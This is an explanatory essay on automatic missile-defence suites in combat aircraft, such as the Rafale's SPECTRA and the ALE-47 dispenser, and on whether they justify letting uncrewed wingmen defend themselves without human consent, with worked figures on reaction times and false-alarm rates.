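# Automatic self-protection in combat aircraft as a precedent for uncrewed wingmen that defend themselves

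## What are self-protection suites and uncrewed wingmen?

A self-protection suite is the linked set of sensors, computer, jammers and decoys that a combat aircraft uses to defend itself against missiles. Many suites can release decoys or start jamming without waiting for the pilot. A well-known example is SPECTRA, which Thales developed with the missile maker MBDA for the French Rafale fighter. An uncrewed wingman is a combat aircraft with no one aboard that flies with a crewed aircraft and takes tasks from it. Several air forces are testing or buying such aircraft, and some of these aircraft have begun to fire missiles. Air forces already let a machine respond to an incoming missile on the pilot's behalf. The question is whether that precedent justifies letting a wingman shoot the missile down without asking anyone, or even attack the aircraft that launched it or the radar guiding it.

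### How missiles find an aircraft

Most missiles that threaten aircraft find them by radar or by heat. A radar transmits radio waves and picks up the echo. The echo's delay gives the target's distance, and its shift in frequency shows how fast the target is approaching or moving away.

Radar-guided missiles use that echo in several ways. In some systems, a radar on the ground tracks both the aircraft and the missile, and a transmitter sends the missile steering commands. In semi-active homing, a radar on the launching aircraft, ship or vehicle illuminates the target and a receiver in the missile's nose follows the reflection, so the launcher has to keep its radar on the target until the missile arrives. An active missile carries its own small radar. The American AIM-120, which US and Australian wingmen have fired in tests, is guided first by internal navigation and radio updates from the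 launching aircraft, then by its own radar for the last stretch.

A heat-seeking missile carries an infrared sensor that detects the aircraft's hot engine and exhaust or, in newer types, forms an image of the whole aircraft. The missile steers to keep that source in view. It transmits nothing, so a radar detector can't pick it up, and it usually needs no help from the launcher after launch. Some are small enough for one soldier to fire from the shoulder.

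Neither kind of missile has to hit the aircraft. A fuze sets off the warhead when the missile comes close, and the fragments do the damage. A defense that relies on making the missile miss must therefore make it miss by a good distance.

### How an aircraft defends itself

A self-protection suite first warns the crew of threats. A radar warning receiver is a set of antennas and electronics that detects and identifies radars illuminating the aircraft. It measures the signal, compares it with a threat library (stored data on how to recognize and respond to each threat) and shows the crew the radar's type and direction. A change in the signal can reveal that a radar has switched from searching the sky to tracking the aircraft.

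A missile warning system detects the approaching missile itself, usually by its heat, the ultraviolet glow of its rocket motor or a radar echo. This may be the only warning the crew gets of a heat-seeking missile, which a radar warning receiver cannot detect. Some suites add laser warning detectors, because some weapons use a laser to measure the distance to a target or to guide a missile.

The response can be electronic, using a jammer that transmits radio signals to interfere with the enemy radar. The jammer either buries the aircraft's echo in noise or imitates the echo so that the aircraft appears to be somewhere else. A related device for heat-seeking missiles, common on helicopters and transports, points a laser at the missile's sensor and disrupts its tracking.

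The other responses are physical decoys. Chaff is a cloud of very thin metal-coated fibers that reflects radar and creates a false target. British bombers dropped an early form of it, strips of foil, over Hamburg in July 1943. Flares burn hot enough to imitate an engine and draw a heat-seeking missile away. Dispensers in the aircraft's body or wings, such as the American ALE-47, release both, and each cartridge works once. A towed decoy is a small transmitter on a cable behind the aircraft. It sends out a signal that resembles the aircraft's own radar echo, so that a radar-guided missile steers toward the decoy and explodes there, a cable's length from the aircraft.

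All of these are soft-kill defenses, which make a missile miss by decoying, jamming or blinding it. The missile flies on intact until it hits the ground or destroys itself. Hard kill means destroying or damaging the incoming missile with a projectile, a burst of fragments, another missile or a powerful laser. Navies have long put hard-kill defenses on ships, and several armies put them on tanks. Combat aircraft have relied almost entirely on soft kill, so the automatic responses that pilots are used to, with few exceptions, fire no weapon.

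### What an uncrewed wingman is

A wingman is a pilot who flies in support of a leader, watching the parts of the sky the leader cannot watch and adding weapons to the fight. An uncrewed wingman is an aircraft that does this job without a pilot aboard. It differs from the remotely piloted drones of the past two decades, which a crew on the ground flies by radio link. *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, a 2024 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes uncrewed aircraft that operate under the command of pilots in crewed fighters and can follow orders without step-by-step instructions, even in combat. The paper lists electronic warfare, reconnaissance and dogfighting among the missions that Air Force leaders have in mind.

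Much of the appeal of uncrewed wingmen is their lower cost. An aircraft with no pilot needs no ejection seat, cockpit displays or oxygen. CSIS discussed the program in the context of a US fighter fleet that had become older and smaller while each new type became more expensive. Commanders can also more readily send a cheaper aircraft into areas heavily defended by missiles. That makes the wingman a likely target and raises the question of how much equipment is worth fitting to protect it.

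The United States is furthest along toward a large fleet. In June 2026 its Air Force ordered two types into production under the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program, the FQ-42 from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* says the service wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and intends to field about 1,000. In July, *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reported that Anduril's prototype, the YFQ-44A, had fired an AIM-120 missile over the Mojave Desert. General Atomics' YFQ-42A followed in November and was the first aircraft of this class to fire from an internal weapons bay, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026). *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) notes that the target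 existed only as data, so the shot tested the launch and the data link more than the missile's ability to destroy a target.

Rogoway adds that Australia and Turkey had fired missiles from their own aircraft before the YFQ-42A did. Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, built by Boeing, has since dropped its first bomb, less than a year after firing its first air-to-air missile (Australian Defence Magazine, *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike*, 2026). Australia was on track to have ten Ghost Bats in operation by 2028, Arthur reported in February (*Australia prepares for next batch of ‘Ghost Bat’ warplane buddy drones*, 2026). Turkey's Kizilelma, a jet from the drone maker Baykar, has shot down an aerial target with a radar-guided missile.

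Europe has further to go, and its largest project has broken up. France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, later joined by Spain, to develop a new fighter, drones to support it and a secure network, the "combat cloud", to link them. *France and Germany drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026) reports that Paris and Berlin gave up the joint fighter in June 2026 after months of dispute over control and specifications. A German official told AFP that the network would continue as a European system, according to *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (Space War, 2026). But *Dassault's Trappier Floats a Super-Rafale Fallback and Confirms an Airbus Eurodrone Rupture* (Großwald, 2026), published in a defense newsletter, interprets testimony by Dassault's chief to the French Senate as a sign that the network would fail too.

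France now plans to develop a successor to the Rafale on its own, with milestones in 2027 and 2029 (Lausson, *Successeur du Rafale*, 2026). Its wingmen should come sooner, with the first trials beside the Rafale planned for 2028 and combat drones working with the F5, the Rafale's next major version, planned for the late 2030s (Business Standard, *France plans trials of AI-powered 'wingmen' for Rafale jets by 2028*, 2026). The French procurement agency has asked industry about an aircraft that could carry 500 kilograms and fight more than 1,000 kilometers from base. In the spring, France had still not formally decided to launch a separate stealth drone program to help the F5 suppress air defenses, according to Air Data News' *France set to fund Rafale F5 alone*.

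The other European fighter project is the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) of Britain, Italy and Japan, which received a £4.6 billion development contract in July, according to Großwald. Linnemann (2026), in *Schweden oder Briten*, reported that Germany had not yet decided in late October whether to join GCAP or build a fighter with Sweden and Spain. Britain also announced its own wingman, Storm Fighter, in July. Σταύρου (2026), in *StormFighter*, puts the funding at £300 million and lists the F-35, the Eurofighter and the GCAP fighter as the aircraft it would accompany. BAE Systems showed a candidate design, the Brontanax, within days, according to Young (2026), in *UK’s BAE enters uncrewed fighter competition with ‘Brontanax’*. Britain canceled an earlier wingman project, Mosquito, in 2022, and Thomas (2026), in *Will Storm Fighter suffer the same fate as Mosquito?*, raised the possibility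 that Storm Fighter could be canceled too.

The U.S. Air Force buys its uncrewed wingmen separately from the software that flies their missions. Six companies hold contracts for that software, and the service expects to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. A government-owned standard should let any of the six programs run on different airframes. A wingman's behavior under attack therefore depends partly on which program it carries, and the Air Force could change that behavior across a fleet without modifying the aircraft.

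### Three categories of autonomy

US policy, in Pentagon Directive 3000.09, distinguishes systems by who selects the target. Its terms are narrower than the common use of "autonomous" for anything that flies without a pilot.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets that a person has selected. A heat-seeking missile that a pilot has aimed at a particular aircraft is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself all the way to the target.

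An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Similarly, once someone installs a fire sprinkler and turns on the water, heat alone opens the valve, and nobody chooses which fire to put out or when.

An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon system that a person can watch and stop. Adaptive cruise control is similar, since it brakes on its own to keep its distance from the car in front while the driver watches the road and can take over at any moment. How well this supervision works depends on how much time the person has to step in.

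These terms describe how a weapon comes to engage a target, not how well the aircraft flies itself. A wingman could take off, hold formation and avoid a storm without help and still count as semi-autonomous if a person selects everything it shoots at. The US Air Force calls its new aircraft "semi-autonomous", but it applies the word to flying as well as fighting, so the label does not settle how the policy would class a wingman that fired at a missile no person had selected.

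### The argument from precedent

The case for extending automatic defense from the crewed fighter to the wingman has five steps.

1. Armed forces accept automatic responses to incoming missiles.
2. They accept them because time is short and the response harms no one.
3. An uncrewed wingman faces the same attack.
4. So an uncrewed wingman may respond automatically.
5. Shooting the missile down is such a response.

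Each step can be questioned. Whether armed forces accept automatic responses is a factual question, and the answer may depend on the aircraft, the countermeasure and the setting the crew has chosen. Why they accept them is harder to establish, because shortage of time and harmlessness are separate reasons and either might be the main one. A wingman may well meet the same missile as a crewed fighter, but it has no pilot to save, and someone has to say whether that changes what it may do. The permission in step 4 depends on both the threat and the reasons for accepting automatic responses applying to the wingman. Step 5 puts hard kill in the same class as the more familiar flares, chaff and jamming.

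Even if every step holds, the argument covers only attacks on the missile. Extending it to the aircraft that launched the missile, or the radar that guided it, would need a further step, and those targets may have people in them.

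## How does a self-protection suite decide to respond?

The argument from precedent starts from the claim that armed forces accept automatic responses to incoming missiles. What they have accepted depends on how much the machine decides in flight and how much people decide before takeoff. The suite follows the same steps for every threat. When a Rafale comes within range of a ground battery with radar-guided missiles, for example, its suite detects the radar signal, matches it against the threat library, ranks the threat against others and selects a response. The crew or the machine then authorizes the response, the aircraft releases it, and the suite checks the result.

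### Detecting and identifying the threat

The battery's radar sweeps across the Rafale, and SPECTRA's antennas pick up a train of radio pulses. The receivers measure features such as the signal's frequency and the spacing of the pulses. According to Thales, they find the radar's direction by interferometry, which compares the same wave as it reaches antennas a short distance apart. They can also estimate the distance to the radar without transmitting. Other sensors detect lasers and the heat of a missile. Only the infrared sensors would detect a heat-seeking missile.

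A central computer then fuses these reports, working out which ones concern the same object. If a radar signal and the heat of a rocket motor arrive from the same direction a few seconds apart, they probably belong to one attack. The computer produces a set of tracks, each with a direction, a rough distance and a description of the signal. The Rafale can also use these tracks to aim its weapons.

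The sensors can miss a missile or report one that isn't there, and the computer can merge two threats into one or split one into two. Any mistake at this stage carries through to the response, because the later steps use only what this stage produces.

After India and Pakistan fought over Kashmir in May 2025, the French deputy Chavent (2025) stated in a written question to the government, *Rafale, SPECTRA et LPI*, that a Pakistani J-10C had shot down at least one Indian Rafale. He added that SPECTRA had apparently neither detected nor disrupted the attack. He cited unnamed American analysts and intelligence from unnamed NATO partners for the loss, but offered no evidence of what the suite had done. The loss alone doesn't show which step failed. The sensors may have missed the missile, or the suite may have warned a pilot who had no room left to escape, or released decoys that didn't work.

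Next, the computer compares the signal with the threat library. Each entry describes a radar by the range of values its signal can take. If the match is good, the computer can identify the radar and often its purpose, such as tracking targets for a certain missile system.

Praetorian, the Eurofighter's suite, identifies radars in much the same way. *Praetorian Today*, from EuroDASS, the four-company consortium that builds the suite, describes a database of radar signatures that identifies the radar and so the aircraft or vehicle carrying it. A cockpit map then shows how far each threat can reach, and the pilot can fly around it. Avoiding the threat is often the best outcome, because the suite then doesn't have to respond.

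When two radars have similar signals, the computer may mistake one for the other. If a radar isn't in the library, the computer cannot identify it. The suite can still warn the crew that something is illuminating the aircraft, but it has no response tailored to that radar.

### Ranking threats and choosing a response

By now a second radar, on an enemy fighter, may also be tracking the Rafale. The computer has to rank the two radars by urgency, using their identities, their positions and what each is doing. A radar guiding a missile is normally more urgent than one that is searching. According to *SPECTRA*, the current product page from the maker, Thales, the central computer does this ranking and also activates the countermeasures.

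Ranking threats correctly matters more as air defenses grow denser. *Enhancing the Typhoon's Praetorian guard* (2026), by Leonardo, which leads the EuroDASS consortium, treats simultaneous threats as a defining problem for today's crews. It describes Praetorian as a system that sets priorities and coordinates responses to several types of threat at once. The jammer's power and the stock of cartridges are both limited, so a wrong ranking or a misidentification in the matching step can waste them on the lesser threat.

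The computer then selects a response to the most urgent threat. Against a radar-guided missile, SPECTRA can jam, release chaff or do both. Its jamming antennas steer the signal electronically toward the sector where it is needed. Thales says this makes the jamming more effective and less likely to be picked up by enemy sensors.

A response can give the aircraft away. Romain Lechâble, a Rafale pilot on secondment to Dassault, gives an example in his chapter of *Regards croisés sur la guerre électronique* (Letertre, Justel and colleagues, 2019), in which four French officers write in their own names. An aircraft drops chaff near a search radar, and after 22 minutes the drifting cloud has blanked out a patch of the radar screen about 15 kilometers wide and 35 kilometers long. The operator can't see into the patch or fire blindly at it, but can warn the rest of the air defense network. Even a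 response that works can therefore alert the enemy, so the people who program a suite have to decide when it should not respond as well as when it should.

Thales also lists maneuvering as a possible response, alone or combined with jamming and decoys. The pilot flies the maneuver in a Rafale, but flight software would have to do so on an uncrewed wingman. A complete automatic defense would therefore include control of the aircraft's path.

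For decoys, the selected response is a program, a stored instruction that sets which cartridges to release, how many, and in what pattern and rhythm. The wrong program can waste cartridges on a missile they don't affect. Once the computer has picked a program, it needs only permission to run it.

### Who gives consent

Published accounts of SPECTRA differ on whether the pilot or the computer decides to respond. Thales's page says the central computer "activates" the countermeasures, but a few lines later it says "the pilot and the system" react. Dassault Aviation's *Detect and pursue* describes the suite as enabling the pilot to react and gives the machine no part in the decision. These descriptions could all fit one aircraft with several settings. They are also sales material, and a company may emphasize the computer or the pilot depending on the audience.

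The French air force has published little about how SPECTRA, the Rafale's self-protection suite, decides to respond. Its 2021 brochure, Ministère des Armées' *Dassault Rafale F3-R*, lists SPECTRA among the improved systems but doesn't describe what it does on its own. The brochure does describe another automatic function, which keeps the aircraft from hitting the ground, and presents it as a safety net for a pilot who has blacked out. The air force seems willing to tell the public that a machine may take over to save a pilot's life, so its silence on SPECTRA is more likely due to secrecy about electronic warfare than to embarrassment about automation.

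That secrecy extends across the field. Withington wrote in 2019, in *Rafale F4 to get upgraded SPECTRA fire control radar avoidance system*, that Thales and MBDA had released few details of the suite's performance against radar. The introduction to the French officers' collection says more bluntly that people who know the subject rarely speak about it, and that those who write about it lack access. Lechâble does mention automation in a footnote, which lists automatic self-protection against shoulder-fired missiles among the technologies that help an aircraft penetrate defended airspace at very low altitude. He doesn't attribute it to SPECTRA or any other suite.

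SPECTRA can therefore activate countermeasures by itself, but there is no public information on which ones it releases without the pilot or under which settings. EuroDASS is more specific about Praetorian, saying that its missile warning system can trigger the chaff and flare dispensers automatically.

The American ALE-47 dispenser shows more clearly where a person fits in. BAE Systems' *ALE-47 Airborne Countermeasures Dispenser System* reports more than 4,000 installed systems on 37 types of aircraft in 30 countries. Symetrics Industries' *AN/ALE-47 CMDS*, a 2012 brochure from another manufacturer, divides the work into receiving and analyzing threat data, selecting the response and consenting to release. In manual mode the crew does all of this, choosing from programs stored in advance. In automatic mode the dispenser does all of it, and the brochure uses the word "consents" for the machine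 as well. In semi-automatic mode the dispenser analyzes and selects, and the crew consents.

If the dispenser's computer fails, the crew can still release cartridges from the cockpit in bypass mode, which doesn't use the stored programs. *TM 1-1520-240-10*, the US Army's operator's manual for the CH-47 Chinook transport helicopter, says the pilot or copilot does this with a switch on the control stick. The manual also contradicts the brochure on semi-automatic mode.

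| Mode | Who assesses the threat | Who picks the program | Who consents to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The dispenser's computer, from sensor data | The computer | The computer |
| Semi-automatic | The computer, from sensor data | The computer | The crew, according to Symetrics Industries; the computer, on the CH-47 in *TM 1-1520-240-10* |
| Manual | The crew | The crew, from stored programs | The crew |
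| Bypass | The crew | Nobody; the crew releases cartridges directly | The crew |

The Chinook manual describes the dispenser's semi-automatic and automatic modes in identical words. In both, the crew can release flares by hand, and the dispenser also releases them "without operator action" when the helicopter's missile detector reports a threat. The maintenance manual, *TM 55-1520-240-23-10*, lists both modes as "operator/sensor activated" and also says the dispenser responds automatically to the missile detector in both.

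The most likely explanation is that the brochure describes the product in general and the manuals describe one installation. The ALE-47 can take warnings from radar receivers, laser receivers, jammers and missile warning systems. On this Chinook, the switches for the radar warning receiver, the jammer and chaff are marked "not used". The dispenser's automatic modes respond to the missile detector, mainly by releasing flares. A crew may have time to consider the machine's suggestion when the threat is a distant radar, but has almost none when a missile is in flight, so a setting that waits for consent would be of little use. This explanation fits the equipment, though the Army may have had another reason for making the two positions work alike.

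Citizendium's *ALE-47*, an unapproved draft in an online encyclopedia, gives a third version, in which the crew picks the type and number of cartridges in semi-automatic mode and the dispenser then times and starts the release. The draft is a weak source, and its account matches neither the brochure nor the manuals.

The label on the switch therefore doesn't reliably show whether a person approves each release. Whether the ALE-47 is an example of human consent or of its absence depends on the aircraft and the mode, so anyone citing it needs to name both. "Semi-automatic" here is also unrelated to "semi-autonomous" in US weapons policy.

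In automatic mode, people make their part of the decision in advance. Someone turns the switch to automatic before the missile appears, and that choice covers every missile the sensors report until someone turns it back. The Chinook's crew can also shut out the missile detector or block a particular type of cartridge. According to *TM 1-1520-240-10*, a safety pin cuts the firing power until someone removes the pin. Through these controls, people give the suite permission to respond without knowing which missile, if any, it will respond to.

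BAE Systems recommends the automatic setting, saying it "maximizes protection". The company also advertises the ALE-47 with the line "it thinks for itself". The Army's manual describes a simpler process, in which a computer receives data from the missile detector, works out which stored response to use and sends a command to fire.

### Release and checking

After consent, the remaining steps are automatic. On the Chinook, the computer sends its command to one of two sequencers, electronic units that each control two of the helicopter's four dispensers. Each dispenser holds up to 30 cartridges. The sequencer finds a dispenser with the right cartridge and fires it with an electrical pulse. The sequencers also count the remaining cartridges, detect misfires, and report both to the computer.

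The computer can tell from the count whether the flares have left the helicopter, but the suite has to keep watching the missile to find out whether it has followed them. Praetorian's missile warning system is a small radar, and EuroDASS says it can track several missiles at once, even after their motors have burned out. Such a system could in principle show whether a missile is still closing in, so that the suite or the pilot can respond again.

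Even a clear miss is hard to interpret. The missile may have followed a decoy, but it may also have run out of energy, lost its guidance signal or malfunctioned. A suite that counts every miss as a success will overestimate how well its countermeasure programs work.

Specialists check the data more carefully after landing. They download what SPECTRA's sensors recorded during the flight to a ground center for detailed analysis, then use the results to update the master threat library and produce new files for later missions. When an aircraft is shot down, its own recording is not available. Other aircraft in the formation may have recorded part of the engagement, but the ground center will generally have less information about missiles that hit than about those that missed.

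### Who writes the threat library

The people who write the library decide in advance most of what the computer does in flight. For each threat, they choose how close a match must be and which response to attach. They must also include friendly and civilian radars so that the suite doesn't treat them as hostile.

The aircraft's maker shares these choices with the air forces that fly it. Dassault Aviation says that users can define and update SPECTRA's library with "total autonomy". Leonardo says much the same of Praetorian, and that an air force can revise its own data without waiting for an international update. Two countries could therefore fly the same aircraft with the same suite and get different responses to the same radar. One might have better intelligence about the radar, prefer to save its decoys, or worry more about revealing its aircraft's position.

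In France, a small group of specialists does this work. The air force has an electronic warfare programming and training squadron, EPIGE, at Mont-de-Marsan. According to EGE's *Guerre électronique et anti-robotique*, a student report from the 2025–26 academic year, training for some posts in the squadron's intelligence division takes at least two to three years, and becoming experienced takes up to six. The squadron's name suggests that it programs the Rafale's suite, although the report isn't explicit about this.

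Lechâble argues that an engineer who designed the equipment is not qualified to program it alone before a crew leaves for combat. The programmer also has to know the enemy's techniques, and that knowledge depends on recordings from sensitive receivers close to the threat. He wanted engineers and military specialists to work in joint teams and share confidential data.

The United States also divides this work among several groups. *Air Force Instruction 10-703*, an older US document on changing the programs as threats change, involves several agencies and makes each responsible for timely and accurate work. Aircrew may also help write the programs at squadron level. FAS's *AN/ALE-47*, from around the late 1990s, describes a dispenser that follows a program the aircrew developed. On the Chinook, the file that sets the type, order and number of cartridges is separate from the software that runs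 the dispenser, so users can change the response without rewriting that software.

A library describes the threats that its authors knew about when they finished it. Thierry Tesson, one of two deputies who led a French parliamentary inquiry into electronic warfare, told the defense committee in February 2026 that software in Ukraine changes every one to two months and hardware about every six (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 36*, 2026). His figures cover electronic warfare as a whole, much of it against drones, and the radars of large missile systems may change more slowly. Still, a library that takes a year to revise could be out of date for much of its time in use.

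At the same hearing, Tesson's colleague Didier Lemaire told the committee that French military aircraft carry self-protection systems of unequal performance, which affects where commanders can send them. He singled out transport aircraft and helicopters as needing substantial work. The precedent for the wingman is therefore a range of suites, each with its own library and settings, rather than a single standard of automatic defense.

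### Suites that learn

A suite with a fixed library responds the same way whenever it receives the same signal under the same settings, which makes it fairly easy to test. Engineers can play a recorded radar signal into the suite and check that it responds correctly. The suite is less reliable when a signal matches no entry in its library.

Machine learning can help a suite deal with unfamiliar radar signals. Engineers train a model on many recorded examples instead of writing an exact description of each radar. The model can then estimate what an unfamiliar signal most resembles, such as a known radar operating in a new setting. A more ambitious system would also devise its own jamming, observe how the radar reacts and adjust. In 2012, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a program to let aircraft generate countermeasures in flight against radars that were not in any library.

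Parts of this have now been used in battle, though in a different role. Theatrum Belli's *Guerre électronique* (2026) summarizes the French inquiry's findings from Ukraine on "cognitive electronic warfare", in which tools analyze an enemy signal and generate, in real time, a transmission designed to break a chosen radio link. This is good evidence that a machine can compose jamming in combat, but weaker evidence that it can protect an aircraft. An aircraft that fails to stop a missile may not get a second attempt, whereas an operator who fails to break a radio link can often try again.

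Learning systems can also help on the ground or well away from the fight. According to EGE, France is due to receive three Archange aircraft by 2027, which will use AI to help intercept and map radar and radio signals. Aircraft of this kind collect the data used to build threat libraries. If the software mislabels a signal at this stage, an analyst has a chance to correct it before any suite acts on it. Lechâble expected specialists to need this help because recordings were accumulating faster than people could sort them.

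The public plans for Europe's fighter suites are more cautious. Janes reported in 2019 that Praetorian's basic design dated from the late 1980s and early 1990s and made further expansion difficult. In its 2026 account of the next upgrade, Leonardo promises wider frequency coverage, better handling of data in crowded conditions and closer work with the Eurofighter's new radars, but doesn't mention machine learning. For the Rafale, Lechâble pointed to Man-Machine Teaming, a French government project with Dassault and Thales. He hoped it would lead to systems that learn from a situation almost at once and adapt, but he was describing research for a future combat system rather than a function of SPECTRA.

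How much machine learning changes people's role depends on what the model is allowed to do. If it only identifies the signal, the suite can still choose its response from a list that people have approved. They can also require high confidence before the suite acts on the identification, and set a standard response for when confidence is low. If the model also generates the response, nobody has seen that response before the aircraft uses it. People have approved only the training, tests and limits, which gives them much looser control than choosing the response to a particular missile.

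Lechâble thought people would probably have to stay in the front line of electronic combat. Although pilots have only two or three seconds for some decisions, he considered automation vulnerable to unforeseen events. An unfamiliar signal is one such event. A suite that learns would therefore take over the part of the work for which he most wanted a human present. The long record of suites with fixed libraries offers little evidence of how well it would do.

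## Why is the pilot left out, and what does a false alarm cost?

A pilot would be too slow to release decoys against some missiles, which is the usual reason for letting a suite release them without asking. Against other missiles the pilot has time to press a button, so the case for automation depends on a mistaken release having only minor consequences. For the wingman, lack of time could justify automating any defense against a fast missile, including one that fires a weapon. The second argument covers only defenses that have minor consequences when used by mistake.

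### How many seconds the pilot has

Some crews have had to spot missiles by eye and release flares by hand. *TM 55-1510-222-10*, a US Army operator's manual, makes the pilot and copilot responsible for scanning the terrain for missiles. Whoever sees a launch first presses the flare button, and keeps firing flares if there are more launches. Under the manual, they may fire only if they have seen a launch or a radar-guided weapon has locked on to them. The one exception is testing a dispenser that may be faulty, which they may do only over a non-hostile area.

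This method fails if nobody is looking in the right direction. A missile warning system solves that problem equally well whether or not a person has to approve the flares. Releasing them without the pilot's approval saves only the time the pilot needs to respond.

The table below uses round numbers to illustrate how much time that is, and doesn't describe any particular missile or suite. The figures are for a shoulder-fired missile that averages 500 meters per second, a warning system that takes about 1 second to detect it, and a pilot who needs 1.5 seconds to respond. A computer's approval takes so little time that it appears as zero.

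| | Launch from 3 km | Launch from 1.5 km |
|---|---|---|
| Missile's flight time | 6 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Left after the warning | 5 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Left for the flares if the computer approves | 5 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Left for the flares if the pilot approves | 3.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |

The remaining half second is very little time for the flares to ignite and separate, and for the missile to turn toward them early enough to pass well clear of the aircraft. The missile travels 750 meters while the pilot responds, which is half the distance of the shorter flight.

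A response time of 1.5 seconds is also optimistic. It assumes that the pilot is expecting the warning, has a hand near the switch and believes the display, and it leaves no time for judgment. To check that the missile is real, the pilot would have to find it by eye, perhaps at night or behind the aircraft, and few could do that in five seconds. A pilot who had to approve every release would mostly be reacting to the warning without checking it. Requiring approval would therefore delay the release without adding any real decision, which is a better reason to leave the pilot out than speed alone.

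Crews can also avoid having to react to a missile in flight by releasing flares before anyone has fired, for example when approaching an airfield where they expect an attack. A person still decides when to release them, but the crew uses up flares even if no missile comes.

A long-range missile fired from 60 kilometers away takes a minute to arrive if it averages 1,000 meters per second, again an illustrative figure, but the target's crew may not know about it for most of that minute. If the first clear sign is the missile's own radar switching on 15 kilometers away, the crew has 15 seconds, or 12.5 after the same allowances for warning and response. That is enough time to approve jamming or chaff, though the pilot would also be turning hard and watching for other missiles.

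The time available therefore depends on how early someone notices the missile. A sensor that detected the launch would give the pilot most of the minute, so better sensors weaken the argument that only an automatic response is fast enough. An air force might still want an automatic response to reduce a busy pilot's workload, which is a sensible reason to automate chaff but a weak reason to let a machine fire a weapon.

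### How often warnings are false

Fires, gunfire and industrial flames can look like a missile to a warning system that detects heat or ultraviolet light. Designers have to decide how closely a signal must resemble a missile before the system reacts. A stricter standard reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more missiles.

Even a good system will give mostly false warnings if attacks are rare. Suppose that it gives one false warning every 10 flight hours, and that someone fires a missile at the aircraft once every 1,000 hours. In 1,000 hours the crew gets 100 false warnings and one real one, so about 1 warning in 100 is real. In general, let F be the number of false warnings per hour, L the number of launches per hour and d the fraction of launches that the system detects. Then:

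Share of warnings that are real = dL / (dL + F)

With F at 0.1, L at 0.001 and d at 1, the share is 0.001 / 0.101, or 0.99 percent. If the system missed one launch in ten, the share would fall only to 0.89 percent. The share depends far more on how often the system gives false warnings and how dangerous the area is, as these invented cases show.

| Assumed conditions | False warnings per 1,000 hours | Real launches per 1,000 hours | Share of warnings that are real |
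|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 100 | 1 | About 1 in 100 |
| A system with a tenth of the false warnings | 10 | 1 | 1 in 11 |
| The original system in heavier fighting | 100 | 10 | 1 in 11 |
| The original system in a quiet area | 100 | 0.01 | About 1 in 10,000 |

The same equipment can therefore deserve a crew's attention on one mission and be a nuisance on another.

Published false-alarm rates are scarce, but the US Army once found a system's rate too high to accept. The Common Missile Warning System detects heat-seeking missiles and automatically orders the release of flares. The Army tested it against live missiles in New Mexico in October 2004, then sent it to the Middle East on 63 helicopters and five small airplanes. According to the fiscal 2005 report by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), *Advanced Threat Infrared Countermeasures/Common Missile Warning System (ATIRCM/CMWS)*,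 the Army stopped using the system because of its high false-alarm rate, then allowed it again once crews had more training. The Army also monitored the system closely and hurried to develop better software with the contractor.

Live firings test whether a system detects missiles but reveal little about how often it will falsely report one over a city or a battlefield, so false alarms can easily go unnoticed until the aircraft reach the war. DOT&E links the return to service to training, not new software, which suggests that the Army decided its crews could tolerate many of the errors.

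The episode also helps to separate the two reasons for automation. The Army turned the system off because, for a while, the harm from its errors outweighed the benefit of its speed. Missiles were just as fast during the suspension as before it, so shortage of time alone did not settle whether to leave the system on.

The Army's work on false alarms then led it to adopt software tailored to the wars it was then fighting, and the latest version covered fewer threats. In its report of the same title for fiscal 2006, DOT&E judged the system effective in Iraq and Afghanistan on Chinooks, Black Hawks and C-12 airplanes. It found "substantial effectiveness limitations" elsewhere and called for more development and testing before the Army used the system there. By then about 500 aircraft carried it. The Army had accepted an automatic response by one system, against certain missiles, in two countries.

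False alarms do the most harm when they lead crews to ignore the warning system. Older warning systems on Army helicopters gave so many false alarms that pilots turned them off, according to the Lexington Institute's *Army Force Protection*, a think-tank commentary that blames underfunding. Better equipment had been available for years. *Electronic Warfare*, a 2000 report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, estimated that improving the protection of 1,047 helicopters would cost about $183 million with a warning system and dispenser that Army special operations forces already had, or $314 million with newer ones.

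At the rates assumed in the example, a crew that flies 500 hours gets about 50 false warnings and has roughly a 40 percent chance of ever facing a real missile. A pilot who had to approve each flare release might well hesitate by the fiftieth warning, while a computer would respond as it did to the first. False alarms can therefore strengthen the case for automatic flares, provided the crew leaves the system on.

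The Army's requirements for a later upgrade of the warning system set separate limits on false alarms that release flares and false cues that trigger a laser, according to Haystead, a writer on electronic warfare. The distinction makes sense because each flare can be used only once, while a laser can be used again. A hard-kill defense would need its own limit, presumably a much stricter one.

### What a mistaken release costs

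The most obvious effect of a false alarm is wasted cartridges. A Chinook's four dispensers hold up to 120 in total. If each response used four flares, a full load would cover 30 responses, or 300 flight hours at one false warning every 10 hours. The ground crew reloads long before that. The risk is that several false warnings on a single flight, for instance over burning oil wells, will leave the helicopter short of flares when a real missile appears.

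A release can also give away the aircraft's position, as with Lechâble's chaff cloud, and people can see flares from miles away at night. This does more harm to an aircraft that relies on going unnoticed. If a wingman flies ahead of its leader to find the enemy quietly, one false alarm could spoil the mission for both.

Flares can start fires if they reach the ground still burning. On May 15, 2007, flares from an F-16 on a training mission caused a forest fire at the Warren Grove range in New Jersey. According to the U.S. Air Force's *New Jersey F-16 accident report released* (2007), investigators blamed the pilot for releasing them too low. In September 2016, an F-15C on a homeland defense exercise inadvertently released 13 flares in four minutes from about 5,000 feet over southern New Hampshire, the 104th Fighter Wing (2016) announced.

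A flare can also damage the aircraft carrying it. Australian Defence Magazine's *RAAF investigating damaged AP-3C* reports that a flare malfunctioned and went off on an Australian AP-3C patrol aircraft, damaging the airframe. The crew abandoned the mission and landed in the United Arab Emirates.

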